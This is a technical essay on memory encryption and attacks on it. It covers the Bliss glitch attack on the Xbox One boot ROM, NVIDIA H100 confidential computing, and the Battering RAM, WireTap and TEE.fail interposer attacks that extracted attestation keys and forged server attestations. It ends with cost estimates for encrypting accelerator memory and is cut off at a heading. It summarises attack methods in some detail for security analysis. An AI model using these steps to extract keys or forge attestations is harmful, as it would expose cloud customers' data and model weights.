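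The integrity check covers only certain regions of memory, as it did on the Xbox 360. Over 15 years, Microsoft appears to have extended encryption from code to almost everything, while still authenticating only some regions. The extra storage that authentication needs would explain why it remained limited.

Andrews and Grossman do not say how much area, power or delay the memory encryption added. They describe the area of several graphics features as tiny or very small, but do not say this about encryption. They complain that advanced chips were becoming more expensive to make, and Microsoft had to pay for every square millimetre in every console it sold. The chip measured 360 square millimetres, slightly less than the 2013 model's 375. Microsoft evidently found the overhead of encryption acceptable in a consumer product, which suggests that it was modest.

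Paternoster and colleagues add that Microsoft also designed the same chip for its cloud gaming service. Hardware that can encrypt graphics memory at full speed was therefore meant for data centres as well as consoles, although it is unknown whether Microsoft turns the encryption on there.

| | Xbox One (2013) | Xbox One X (2017) | Xbox Series X (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | 8 GB DDR3 | 12 GB GDDR5 | 16 GB GDDR6 |
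| Peak external bandwidth | 68 GB/s | 326 GB/s | 560 GB/s |
| Encryption | Games; graphics traffic unknown | In hardware; coverage unknown | In hardware, at full bandwidth |
| Authentication | Unknown | In hardware; coverage unknown | Certain regions |
| Replay protection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cost in area, power and delay | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Bliss: two glitches in one start

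Hackers first got into the Xbox One through its software. In 2024 they used an exploit called Collateral Damage to copy games from the console. Memory encryption could not prevent this, because the exploit ran on the processor. But the flaw was in software that Microsoft could update.

In March 2026 Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on the security processor's boot ROM, the one piece of code that Microsoft could not update. TechSpot describes it as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. It works on the original 2013 model.

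The boot ROM contains only about 19 KB of code, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Microsoft wrote it from scratch, and mike_hearn describes it as free of bugs in a summary of the talk. Gaasedelen therefore had to make the processor run the code incorrectly by briefly disturbing its power supply.

Microsoft had expected glitching, since hackers had used it against the Xbox 360. Its engineers added random delays to the boot ROM, so an attacker could not predict when the processor would reach a particular instruction. They disabled the debug connections and status signals that would have revealed its progress. The boot code kept a running hash of the steps it had completed, to detect any the processor skipped. It also ran parts of the startup process in a restricted mode, in which a memory protection unit limited the memory they could use.

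Without the usual status signals, Gaasedelen had to infer what the processor was doing by measuring its power use, watching the signals on its pins and noting when it read its fuses. He used these events as reference points to time a glitch despite the random delays. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that he had to develop new hardware tools to do this.

The attack needs two glitches during the same boot. The first makes the processor skip the loop that sets up the memory protection unit, so restricted code can use memory that should be off limits. The second comes while the processor is copying the header of the next bootloader from the flash chip. An attacker can write anything to the flash chip, so he controls the data in this header. If the glitch corrupts the copying in the right way, the processor jumps into that data and runs it as code.

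Each glitch succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one start in 10,000. Half of all attackers would succeed within about 6,900 attempts, but one in a hundred would need more than 46,000. If each attempt took a second, the average wait would be nearly three hours. By comparison, the reset glitch on the Xbox 360 worked about one time in four.

These odds apply only after the attacker has found the right timing and voltage settings, which took millions of tuning runs, but other attackers could start from Gaasedelen's settings. According to mike_hearn, someone could build the attack into a modchip that would work every time the console was switched on, though each start might take a while. It is unknown whether a modchip would cost more than Chen's $600, but a long wait at every start would put off many owners whatever the price.

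### Why the memory encryption no longer mattered

Bliss runs the attacker's code inside the chip, on the security processor that starts first, so it does not need to break the memory encryption. There is also no ciphertext to attack when the boot ROM begins, because the console has not yet turned on its external memory.

The attacker then controls every later stage. He can alter the next bootloader before it runs, and that bootloader loads the software that runs the rest of the console. The altered bootloader can set up memory encryption as usual. The hardware will then decrypt memory for the attacker's software, as the Xbox 360's did after the reset glitch, and a stronger cipher or a hash tree would not prevent this.

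Semiconductor Engineering notes that the attacker gains control before the console derives its keys or enforces any signatures. The attacker can therefore decrypt every stage of the firmware and bypass all later checks. Schneier on Security calls the break a complete compromise that extends to the hypervisor and the operating system, and adds that access to the security processor also lets the attacker decrypt games.

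Chen's second condition held much better for control of the console than for the secrets inside it. To run unsigned software on a second console, an attacker has to glitch that one too, because breaking the first does not give him Microsoft's private signing keys, which are not in the console. But once he has decrypted a game or a piece of firmware on one console, he can give copies to anyone. If the global key is the same in every console, as its name suggests, a single break could expose it too.

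Microsoft cannot repair the boot ROM, but it could still restrict the consoles that contain it. The attacker can hide his changes from Xbox Live, but mike_hearn points out that the servers can still identify a console as a 2013 model.

Later models reportedly have extra glitch protection, which Weston lists among the features of the One X. Gaasedelen has speculated that a glitch might disable it, because a software or fuse setting can turn it off. Another defence is to run two processors in step and stop if their results differ, so that an attacker would have to cause the same error in both at once. According to a reply to mike_hearn, Nintendo does this in the security processors of the Switch 2.

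### Strong engineering or little to gain?

Bliss came a little over 12 years after the Xbox One went on sale. Pure Xbox (2026) attributes the long wait to the security work that Chen described. Others argue that few people had a reason to attack the console. Most of its games also ran on PCs, often with better graphics, so pirates and cheats could use those instead, and hobbyists had developer mode. Some people who follow console hacking disagree and say that the hackers who broke the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor but could not.

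Comparing the Xbox One with the PlayStation 4 cannot settle the question, even though both went on sale in the same month and used custom AMD chips. Chen claims in the abstract that the PlayStation 4 had also resisted piracy for nearly six years, but hackers had already published kernel exploits for it by then. The PlayStation 4 apparently had no memory encryption, which would support the engineering explanation, but it also had more games that were unavailable on PCs, which would support the other explanation.

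The effort behind Bliss is better evidence of how hard the console was to break than the number of years it lasted, because that effort does not depend on how many people were trying. Gaasedelen found no known bugs in the boot ROM and had to build his own tools to observe it, and his attack's odds of success were about 2,500 times worse than those of the reset glitch. This supports the view that Microsoft's engineers made the console much harder to break. The lack of incentives probably added to the delay, since a larger group of attackers might have put in the same effort sooner.

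The delay was long enough for Microsoft in either case, because Chen's aim was to protect game sales and the Series X had been on sale for more than five years by March 2026.

Neither explanation shows much about how strong the memory encryption is. Collateral Damage and Bliss both gave attackers control of software inside the processor without requiring them to read or alter DRAM from outside. The encryption may have discouraged people from attacking the memory bus, but there is no public record of a serious attempt to break it.

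## AI accelerators: unencrypted memory in the package and attacks on the server around it

On the Xbox One, Microsoft trusted only the processor chip and encrypted games before storing them in memory outside it. NVIDIA trusts the whole package of its H100 data-centre accelerator, which contains a processor chip and 80 GB of HBM. In confidential computing mode, the H100 encrypts data that enters or leaves the package but stores data in HBM unencrypted.

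The server around the accelerator has proved easier to attack than the accelerator's memory. In 2025, researchers used cheap interposers to steal keys from server processors, then used those keys to bypass the accelerator's protection without attacking its memory.

### The encrypted route into the H100

A customer's data reaches the accelerator through the server's main processor. The customer rents a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares the server with others, and the main processor encrypts that machine's memory to keep the cloud company from reading it. Intel's version of this is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

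The main processor blocks attached devices from accessing the virtual machine's private memory, so the accelerator cannot fetch data from it directly. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes NVIDIA's workaround, in which the virtual machine puts an encrypted copy of the data in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies the ciphertext into its package, decrypts it and works on the plaintext. Results go back the same way.

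NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. This standard method encrypts data and computes a check value for it. Each message also has a different 96-bit number, so identical messages produce different ciphertext. The receiver ignores the number that arrives with a message and uses its own count. If an attacker records a message and sends it again later, the count has changed and the check fails.

Unencrypted links put AI models at risk. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, cites work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed models from traffic they observed on memory and PCIe buses.

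The link into the H100 has encryption, authentication and replay protection, which together need almost no storage. Messages arrive in order and the receiver reads each one once, so one counter at each end of a channel is enough. Memory is harder to protect because a processor may read any line at any time after writing it, so each line needs its own counter. Chip makers have mostly dropped replay protection for memory for this reason, though it remains practical on links.

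Encryption slowed the link between the main processor and the H100. NVIDIA measured about 4 GB/s and attributed the limit to how fast the main processor could encrypt data. At that rate, filling the H100's 80 GB of memory takes 20 seconds. The delay matters little for a model that stays loaded, because the accelerator reads the weights from its own memory at full speed.

### Plaintext behind a firewall

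In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) used NVIDIA's patents, its published driver code and their own experiments to work out how the H100 protects the plaintext in its memory. In confidential computing mode, the accelerator can reserve most of its memory, 90% in their example, as a protected region. A hardware firewall stops the rest of the server from reading or writing this region directly, and blocks access to most of the accelerator's control registers. The H100 also disables its debug port in this mode and erases its memory before the next customer can use it.

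Nintendo's similar barrier in the Wii failed because the console left old data in the blocked area and hackers could reach the address wires with tweezers. The H100 erases its memory, so it leaves no old data behind, but the wires to that memory are protected from the same attack only because they are inside the package.

Small security processors on the accelerator run the startup checks and hold the keys. An attacker who took over the right one might be able to read the memory even if it were encrypted, as happened on the Xbox 360 and the Xbox One. NVIDIA evidently took this risk seriously, because it lists countermeasures against glitching among the features it added in the generations before the H100.

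### NVIDIA's reason for trusting the package

Nertney's July 2023 white paper sets three goals. The first two are to stop the server's host software from reading or altering a customer's code and data. The third, which covers basic physical attacks, is that "Interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code." The paper puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope without defining them.

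NVIDIA explained in an introduction to confidential computing for developers that it leaves HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package "secure against everyday physical attack tools". The remark appears in a list of things that confidential computing does not slow down, which suggests that speed was also a consideration, although NVIDIA does not say so.

According to Gu and his co-authors, an attacker targeting HBM would have to open the package and probe the connections inside while the accelerator still worked. In 2025 they called this highly impractical. Their 2026 paper describes it as difficult and risky, because the connections are dense, protective layers cover them, and the attempt would probably destroy the chip. Both papers exclude the attack from their analysis, so neither provides experimental evidence of how hard it is.

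NVIDIA's claim is narrower than that of Microsoft's engineers, who thought nobody could tap HyperTransport in the first Xbox. By saying "everyday", NVIDIA doesn't rule out an attack by a specialist laboratory.

### Blackwell, Rubin and other makers

As of the 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA had disabled multi-accelerator support in the H100's confidential mode. The H100's successor, Blackwell, can also encrypt the links between accelerators. The paper reports that NVIDIA planned to add Trusted I/O to Blackwell, which is meant to let a virtual machine exchange data directly with a verified accelerator instead of through a bounce buffer.

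According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 main processors, encrypts "every bus", including the network that connects the accelerators. Taken literally, this could include the wires between each processor chip and its HBM, but the article does not mention encrypted memory. It gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as about 22 TB/s per accelerator, up from about 8 TB/s for Blackwell. NVIDIA would probably advertise encryption at that speed if it had built it. Plaintext HBM is well documented for the H100 and likely, but not confirmed, for Rubin.

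It is less clear whether other makers encrypt their accelerators' memory. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's rack with AMD's Helios, which has 31 TB of HBM, and says AMD prioritised open standards for connecting accelerators, but it does not say whether AMD encrypts the memory. The same question applies to Google's TPUs, the accelerators it designs for its own data centres, because they also use HBM. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have explored confidential computing for other types of AI chip, whose hardware they can change more freely than NVIDIA's.

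### Three attacks on server memory

NVIDIA's third goal covered DDR memory, which servers hold on plug-in modules. The H100 has no DDR memory, and Nertney's paper leaves the protection of the server's DDR memory to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors". NVIDIA could therefore meet this goal only if Intel's and AMD's memory encryption resisted interposers.

In 2002, Huang sketched Snoop-RAM, an interposer for ordinary PC memory, but modern server memory seemed much harder to tap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. Three attacks in 2025 used equipment costing between $50 and $1,000.

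| Attack | Memory | Equipment and reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Interposer that redirects addresses; under 50 euros | Extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Interposer that only listens, built from second-hand parts; under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Interposer that only listens, with an old logic analyser; under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers and signing keys from an AMD one |

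Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to manipulate the signals between the processor and a memory module so that two addresses lead to the same location. The Wii hackers had done something similar by bridging address contacts. Having two addresses helps an attacker because the processor may enforce its access rules on only one of them.

Some of the same researchers had already created such duplicate addresses in 2024 with BadRAM, an attack that used about $10 of equipment to rewrite the data a memory module stores about its own configuration. Intel and AMD countered it by checking for duplicates when the server starts. *Battering RAM*'s interposer gets past this check because it can redirect addresses after startup.

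Intel had known that this kind of attack would be hard to detect. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021, discusses duplicate addresses at length. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. On servers, its hardware marks each protected line of memory and can detect when an ordinary program uses a duplicate address to reach it. But according to the paper, Intel could not add hardware to detect two protected addresses leading to the same place while the server was running, so it relied on a check at startup.

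The other two attacks came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The first, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, recovered the key that SGX uses to sign attestations. The second, TEE.fail, extended the method to DDR5 and to the newer TDX and SEV-SNP. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its server processors as affected.

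### How listening revealed a key

TEE.fail's equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also cleared the processor's caches so that it had to fetch the data from memory, and they controlled the protected program's execution closely enough to know when to record. An outsider with brief access to the server could not easily do all this, but the company that runs it could.

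Huang looked for a narrow link that already carried the first Xbox's secret, whereas the TEE.fail attack moved its target's secret to a channel the researchers could record.

Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the researchers could recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They applied this to how a processor signs an attestation.

Each signature requires a fresh secret number, k. The code under attack processes k a few bits at a time. It fills a table with a result for each possible value of those bits, then looks up the result it needs at each step. By matching ciphertexts, the researchers could tell which result the code had used and therefore what the bits were. If the code processed four bits at a time, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 lookups would reveal all 256 bits of k.

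Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key from a single signature, using the same formula that exposed Sony's PlayStation 3 key. Sony had revealed k by reusing it, whereas the TEE.fail researchers worked it out from encrypted memory traffic.

AMD had tried to prevent this type of attack with a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. The feature did not help against an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the wires.

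The method works well on keys but poorly on model weights. According to Intel's notice, the attackers built a dictionary of "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of two-byte weights contains eight numbers that the attacker does not know, and the accelerator's owner has no reason to write every possible combination to memory. An attacker who wants the weights would do better to steal a key and use it to obtain them in plaintext.

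### From 256 MB to a terabyte

All three attacks exploited simplifications that Intel and AMD had made to memory encryption for servers. WireTap and TEE.fail relied on recognising repeated ciphertext. Battering RAM also exploited the lack of replay protection, as Miceli's Bad Update had on the Xbox 360 earlier that year.

Intel's original version of SGX, for consumer processors, would have resisted both methods because it had a counter for each line and a hash tree to protect the counters. But *Seculator* (2022) reports that this version could protect at most 256 MB of memory and attributes the limit to the overhead of these protections. A program that needed more had to move data in and out of the protected area, which slowed it down considerably.

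Other sources give different limits, probably because they refer to different generations of processor. *SecScale* describes a version with 128 MB, of which 32 MB held counters and other security data, and Chuang and colleagues give a limit of 512 MB.

Servers needed far more than 256 MB of protected memory. Johnson and colleagues explain that each new level of Intel's tree multiplied the protected memory by eight, so a terabyte, which is 4,096 times as much as 256 MB, would have required four more levels (8⁴ = 4,096), and each could add another trip to memory. If the security data had still taken up a quarter of the protected area, it would have used 256 GB. Keeping more counters on the processor chip instead of adding levels would have required 4,096 times as much on-chip storage.

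Intel removed the tree from its server processors instead, which left only a small delay on each memory access. Intel acknowledged in the paper that server SGX does not protect against hardware that alters or replays memory, and that it keeps data secret from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once but not from one who watches it change. WireTap and TEE.fail carried out attacks that Intel had said the design could not withstand.

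De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare the protections that chip makers now offer. All of them encrypt memory.

| Technology | Suitable for large memory | Detects altered memory | Detects replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Intel SGX | No | Yes | Yes |
| Server version of Intel SGX | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

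TDX's integrity check did not stop TEE.fail, because an attacker who only listens does not alter anything.

Intel still uses the stronger method on the link between two processors in the same server, where Johnson and colleagues describe counters, authentication and replay protection. NVIDIA protects the link into the H100 in much the same way, and both companies protect these links more strongly than their memory.

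### A forged server and a borrowed accelerator

Before sending weights to a rented server, a careful owner asks for two attestations. The main processor signs a statement that it is genuine and is running the expected software in a protected virtual machine. The accelerator signs a similar statement with a key it derives from its hardware identity. If both are valid, the owner sends the weights or the key that decrypts them.

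TEE.fail forged the first statement by extracting Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which a processor uses to certify the keys that sign its attestations. With that key, the researchers could sign a statement that any computer was a protected Intel server, even one with no protection.

For the second attestation, they used a genuine one from an NVIDIA accelerator in a different computer and presented it as their own. NVIDIA's system includes a fresh random number in each request, which stops an attacker from reusing an old answer, but a real accelerator elsewhere can still answer the new request. The owner presumably relies on the protected virtual machine to confirm that the accelerator is attached to it, and the researchers had faked the virtual machine.

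Chuang and colleagues showed that two applications could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both were built on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network.

An attacker in this position does not need to open an accelerator. If the owner accepts the forged attestations and sends a model, the attacker can copy the weights from the server's ordinary memory, so encrypting HBM would not have prevented this attack. Gu and colleagues argue more generally in their 2026 paper that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the accelerator, because the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before the accelerator receives it and fully controls the accelerator's settings.

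Each Intel processor has its own key, unlike the first Xbox consoles, which all shared one. But an owner who accepts any genuine Intel processor will accept statements signed with any of their keys. An attacker who steals the key from one server by tapping it can therefore impersonate many, at least until Intel revokes the key.

Attackers can also steal such keys without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers took over the chip's security processor through a flaw in how it decrypted its firmware. Flaws in the circuit that controls access to the chip's fuses then let them read the secret from which AMD derives the processor's attestation keys. NVIDIA had listed Milan among the processors that could host an H100 in confidential computing mode.

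### The makers' reply

AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for the interposer attacks, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel repeated in a notice the same day that it considers such attacks out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

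Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these technologies are supposed to defend against physical access. The makers' documents support their position, since both had published the limits years earlier, but Schneier's objection is fair given how the industry presents the technology. Johnson and colleagues write that cloud companies want to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", and a cloud company's staff can open its servers. KU Leuven gives maintenance workers and government surveillance as examples of who might install an interposer.

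NVIDIA's position is harder to defend. In 2023 it listed interposers on DDR memory among the attacks it aimed to stop, but it relied on protection from AMD and Intel that did not cover them. Its promise about PCIe is better supported, because that link has its own encryption and replay protection, which none of the three attacks broke.

Some services have responded by checking where a server is. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that confirm that a processor is in a trusted data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks would make a key stolen from a server elsewhere much less useful. But they require the customer to trust whoever runs the approved data centre, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

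### Circuit board, socket and package

The attacks on servers and consoles do not show that anyone can tap HBM, because they targeted wires outside the processor package and HBM's wires are inside it.

| | Game consoles | Server main memory | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the memory | Usually soldered to the circuit board | Modules in sockets | HBM inside the processor's package |
| How an attacker reaches the wires | Touches or solders to the board | Plugs an interposer into the socket | Opens the package without breaking it |
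| Encryption | None on some; code or more on Microsoft's later consoles | Deterministic | None |
| Published attacks through the wires | Wii and PlayStation 3 | Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail | Outside NVIDIA's threat model |

Socketed memory is easier to attack than soldered memory or HBM, because an attacker can add an interposer without soldering to the server. A console's soldered memory takes more skill to attack, but its wires still run across a board that the owner can reach. HBM, like the PlayStation Vita's memory, has neither a socket nor exposed wires.

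De Meulemeester and colleagues support part of NVIDIA's reasoning. They name stronger cryptography and memory built closely into the processor as two thorough defences against attacks on memory. They note that building memory in this way is inflexible and limits its capacity. It protects the H100's 80 GB of HBM, but not the server memory that holds a model on its way to the HBM.

The package is also the only physical protection that HBM has. TEE.fail had to infer a key from patterns in ciphertext after reaching the wires. An attacker who reached the wires inside an H100 would see the weights unencrypted. The attacker would still have to record enough of the memory's many channels to collect the whole model, but could do so in stages.

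NVIDIA's argument doesn't apply to accelerators that use GDDR. The memory chips in these accelerators sit on the circuit board, as they do in a console, so an attacker can reach the wires without opening the processor's package.

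## Whether encryption could keep up with accelerator memory

NVIDIA relies on the H100's package to protect the data in its memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on making models harder to steal from accelerators, gives another reason for leaving HBM unencrypted: encryption would impose "prohibitive overhead on every memory access". Whether the overhead would be prohibitive depends on how many encryption circuits an accelerator would need, how much power they would use, and whether the accelerator also authenticates its memory.

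### From 22 GB/s to 22 TB/s

Each 16-byte AES block goes through ten or more rounds of scrambling. A pipelined engine, like the single circuit Morais proposed for the Xbox 360, has separate hardware for the rounds, so it can accept a new block on every clock cycle. At 1 GHz, one pipeline encrypts

16 bytes × 1 billion cycles per second = 16 GB/s

This speed is ordinary for a commercial design. Synopsys, which licenses circuit designs to chip makers, offers an AES core that handles 16 bytes per cycle.

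The table shows how many of these pipelines each system would need to encrypt all its memory traffic at the peak rate. *The Xbox One* (Shimpi, 2013) gives the bandwidth of the first two consoles. The H100 figure comes from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a proposal for chips that could prove how their owners use them. VentureBeat gives the figures for NVIDIA's two later accelerators.

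| System | External memory | Peak bandwidth | AES pipelines at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | GDDR3 | 22.4 GB/s | 2 |
| Xbox One | DDR3 | 68.3 GB/s | 5 |
| Xbox Series X | GDDR6 | 560 GB/s | 35 |
| H100 | HBM | About 3 TB/s | 188 |
| Blackwell | HBM | About 8 TB/s | 500 |
| Rubin | HBM4 | About 22 TB/s | 1,375 |

Rubin would need 275 times as many pipelines as the Xbox One. The Series X is a fairer comparison, because Microsoft built it to encrypt memory at full bandwidth. The H100 would need about five times as much encryption as the Series X, and Rubin about 39 times as much.

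### One set of engines per memory channel

The 22 TB/s is split across several memory stacks, so no single circuit has to handle all of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, each Rubin accelerator has eight stacks of HBM4. Each stack therefore supplies about 2.75 TB/s, which would take 172 pipelines to encrypt. The stacks are divided into channels, each carrying a small part of the traffic.

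Designers can put encryption engines beside each channel's memory controller. Each line is encrypted independently, so engines on different channels do not have to exchange data. If a designer doubles the number of channels, doubling the engines lets encryption keep pace with memory. An engineer from Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the standard design already places encryption units next to the memory controllers.

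Synopsys sells a larger engine that processes up to 4,096 bits per cycle, or 512 GB/s at 1 GHz. Rubin would need 43 of them.

Performance falls sharply if designers add too few encryption engines. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) simulated a graphics processor (GPU) with six memory controllers and one engine in each. Together the engines encrypted only 48 GB/s, far less than the memory could supply, and matrix multiplication ran 45% to 54% slower. Results like this may partly explain the belief that GPU memory is too fast to encrypt, but the slowdown came from the engines' limited total throughput.

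### Silicon and watts

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) lists a pipelined AES engine that has 78,800 logic gates and uses 165.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If that is the energy for one 16-byte block, encryption uses 1.29 picojoules per bit.

Rubin's 1,375 pipelines would contain 108 million gates, or about 433 million transistors at the usual four per gate. Yuan, Yudha and colleagues report in *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* that an older NVIDIA chip, based on the Volta design, has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. At that chip's average density, the pipelines would occupy 17 square millimetres, or about 2% of its area.

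*53 Gbps Native GF(2^4)^2 Composite-Field AES-Encrypt/Decrypt* describes an engine that was built and measured, and its figures lead to a similar estimate. The engine encrypts 53 gigabits a second and takes up 0.052 square millimetres on a 45-nanometre process. Matching Rubin's bandwidth would take about 3,300 of these engines, with a total area of 173 square millimetres. They would take up 12 square millimetres on Volta's 12-nanometre process if area shrinks with the square of the process size, which is optimistic. NVIDIA now uses denser processes, so the real area should be smaller. Both estimates omit the circuits that store keys, mix in addresses and compute check values.

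Yuan and colleagues estimate a much lower 0.23 square millimetres for 64 engines, but this figure is unreliable. They assume that each engine encrypts 13.6 GB/s, but take its size from a design about 130 times slower, described in Kumar, Suresh and colleagues (2020), *A 4900-μm2 839-Mb/s Side-Channel Attack-Resistant AES-128 in 14-nm CMOS*. With the gate count from Xuan and colleagues, 64 engines would need about 0.8 square millimetres, which is still only 0.1% of the chip.

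Power is a tighter limit than area. It equals the energy per bit multiplied by the number of bits per second:

H100: 1.29 pJ × 24 trillion bits per second = 31 watts

Blackwell: 1.29 pJ × 64 trillion = 83 watts

Rubin: 1.29 pJ × 176 trillion = 227 watts

The fastest version of the H100 can draw 700 watts, so encryption would take about 4% of its power. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 11%, but they include authentication and assume that the H100 does the work on its general-purpose circuits. They allow 75 operations per byte, which at 3 TB/s would use 11% of the chip's computing capacity, and they take the share of power to be the same.

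These figures are uncertain. The 45-nanometre engine used 2.4 picojoules per bit at 53 gigabits a second but only 0.45 at its most efficient setting, so encrypting Rubin's memory traffic would take between 80 and 415 watts. A modern process should need less energy, but the 256-bit keys that NVIDIA uses on its links would need about 40% more, because AES then has 14 rounds instead of ten. Huang also cited power when he objected to encrypting buses in 2002. The problem is more pressing now because bandwidth has grown faster than accelerators' power draw. Rubin has seven times the H100's bandwidth but uses less than seven times the power, so encryption would take a larger share of that power unless the engines also became more efficient.

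Protecting the encryption engines could add much more hardware. An attacker who can open a server might work out the memory key by measuring the chip's power use. *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* (Kumar, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7-gigabit-per-second engine designed to resist this attack. Rubin would need about 25,000 such engines to keep up with its memory.

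Xuan and colleagues try to avoid the growth in hardware by using one AES engine for several blocks. Reusing a pad for every block in a line would be unsafe because neural networks contain many zeros. A zero block encrypts to the pad itself, so the most common ciphertext would probably reveal the pad. Xuan and colleagues therefore combine the shared pad with a different mixture of AES's internal round keys for each block. But combining the ciphertexts of two zero blocks from the same line cancels the shared pad and leaves a mixture of secret round keys. If the engine uses the same mixtures for other lines, an attacker can use this result to compare blocks throughout memory. Separate pipelines avoid this risk but need more hardware.

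### How encryption affects a GPU's speed

Even if the engines can match the memory's bandwidth, each read takes longer because the processor has to decrypt the data. Ordinary processors often hide this delay by computing pads from counters in advance. Direct encryption instead runs the data itself through AES. It needs no counters, but decryption cannot begin until the data arrives.

Yuan and colleagues found that direct encryption works better on GPUs. They simulated 14 general-purpose programs, each for four million cycles, on a model of NVIDIA's Volta with 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The memory had 32 partitions, each with two AES pipelines, enough to match the partition's full speed. The table gives the average drop in instructions the GPU completed per cycle.

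| Protection | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Direct encryption, 40-cycle delay | 1.3% |
| Direct encryption, 160-cycle delay | 5.9% |
| Encryption with counters | 33.1% |
| Encryption with counters, plus a tree to protect them | 43.9% |
| Direct encryption with check values | 42.7% |
| Encryption with counters, check values and a tree | 63.5% |
| Direct encryption with check values and a tree | 71.9% |

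A GPU tolerates delay because it runs thousands of threads and switches to another one while the first waits for data. A longer delay requires more memory requests in progress at once. At Rubin's bandwidth, an extra 40 nanoseconds would mean having another 880 KB of data requested but not yet delivered at any moment (22 TB/s × 40 ns). Some programs cannot make enough requests to cover the delay, and three of the 14 slowed by more than 10% when decryption took 160 cycles.

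These results contradict *CloakLM*'s description of the overhead as prohibitive, at least for direct encryption alone. However, they come from simulations of an older GPU running programs such as graph searches and physical models rather than modern language models.

Measurements of NVIDIA's existing confidential computing mode cannot establish whether encryption could keep up with HBM, because that mode does not encrypt HBM. *LÆGIS*, by Yang and Jog, tested the mode on real hardware, with the accelerator fetching data from the server's main memory as needed. The main processor encrypted that data in software at 1.3 GB/s, less than a tenth of what one AES pipeline can handle.

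### The traffic cost of authentication

Authentication slows a GPU differently, by using memory bandwidth. An 8-byte check value for each 128-byte line adds 8 ÷ 128 = 6.25% to storage, and the same to traffic if the accelerator fetches every check value along with its line. The check values would take up 18 GB of Rubin's 288 GB. If memory traffic were already at its limit, they would reduce the bandwidth left for data from 22 to 20.7 TB/s.

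The 6.25% figure assumes that every byte fetched is used. GPUs typically read at least 32 bytes at a time, which is enough for four check values. A program that reads lines in order can use all four, but a program that jumps around memory may use only one, which raises the extra traffic to 25%.

Replay protection adds counters and a tree. Yuan and colleagues give each 16 KB of memory one large shared counter and 128 small ones, one for each line. This takes up only 0.8% of memory, compared with 11% for Intel's older design. But the GPU has to fetch counters as well as check values, and may also need parts of the tree to verify the counters. In their simulation of the full scheme, check values made up 26% of all memory requests on average, and counters another 22%. Programs that already used most of the bandwidth slowed down badly. The 63.5% drop in the table means that an average program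 would take about 2.7 times as long.

Enlarging the on-chip caches to a total of 6 MB, the size of the GPU's main cache, still left an average performance drop of 46%. Halving the number of AES pipelines made little difference to most programs, because the extra traffic was already limiting their speed.

Later designs reduce the traffic considerably. *Plutus*, by Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, relies on the fact that GPU programs often reuse values. As on the Xbox 360, altered ciphertext decrypts to noise, which is very unlikely to match values the GPU has recently used. If at least three of the four numbers in a 16-byte block match, the GPU can therefore accept the block without fetching a check value. In simulations of the same Volta model, *Plutus* cut the extra energy per instruction from 36.9% to 17.8%.

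Yuan (2023), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs*, reports an average slowdown of 2.01% for a design that compresses both the counters and the data. Compressing a line frees enough room in it for its check value, so one fetch retrieves both. The result may not hold for AI models, because developers often store weights in eight-bit or even four-bit formats, which leaves less to compress.

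### Why weights are easier to protect

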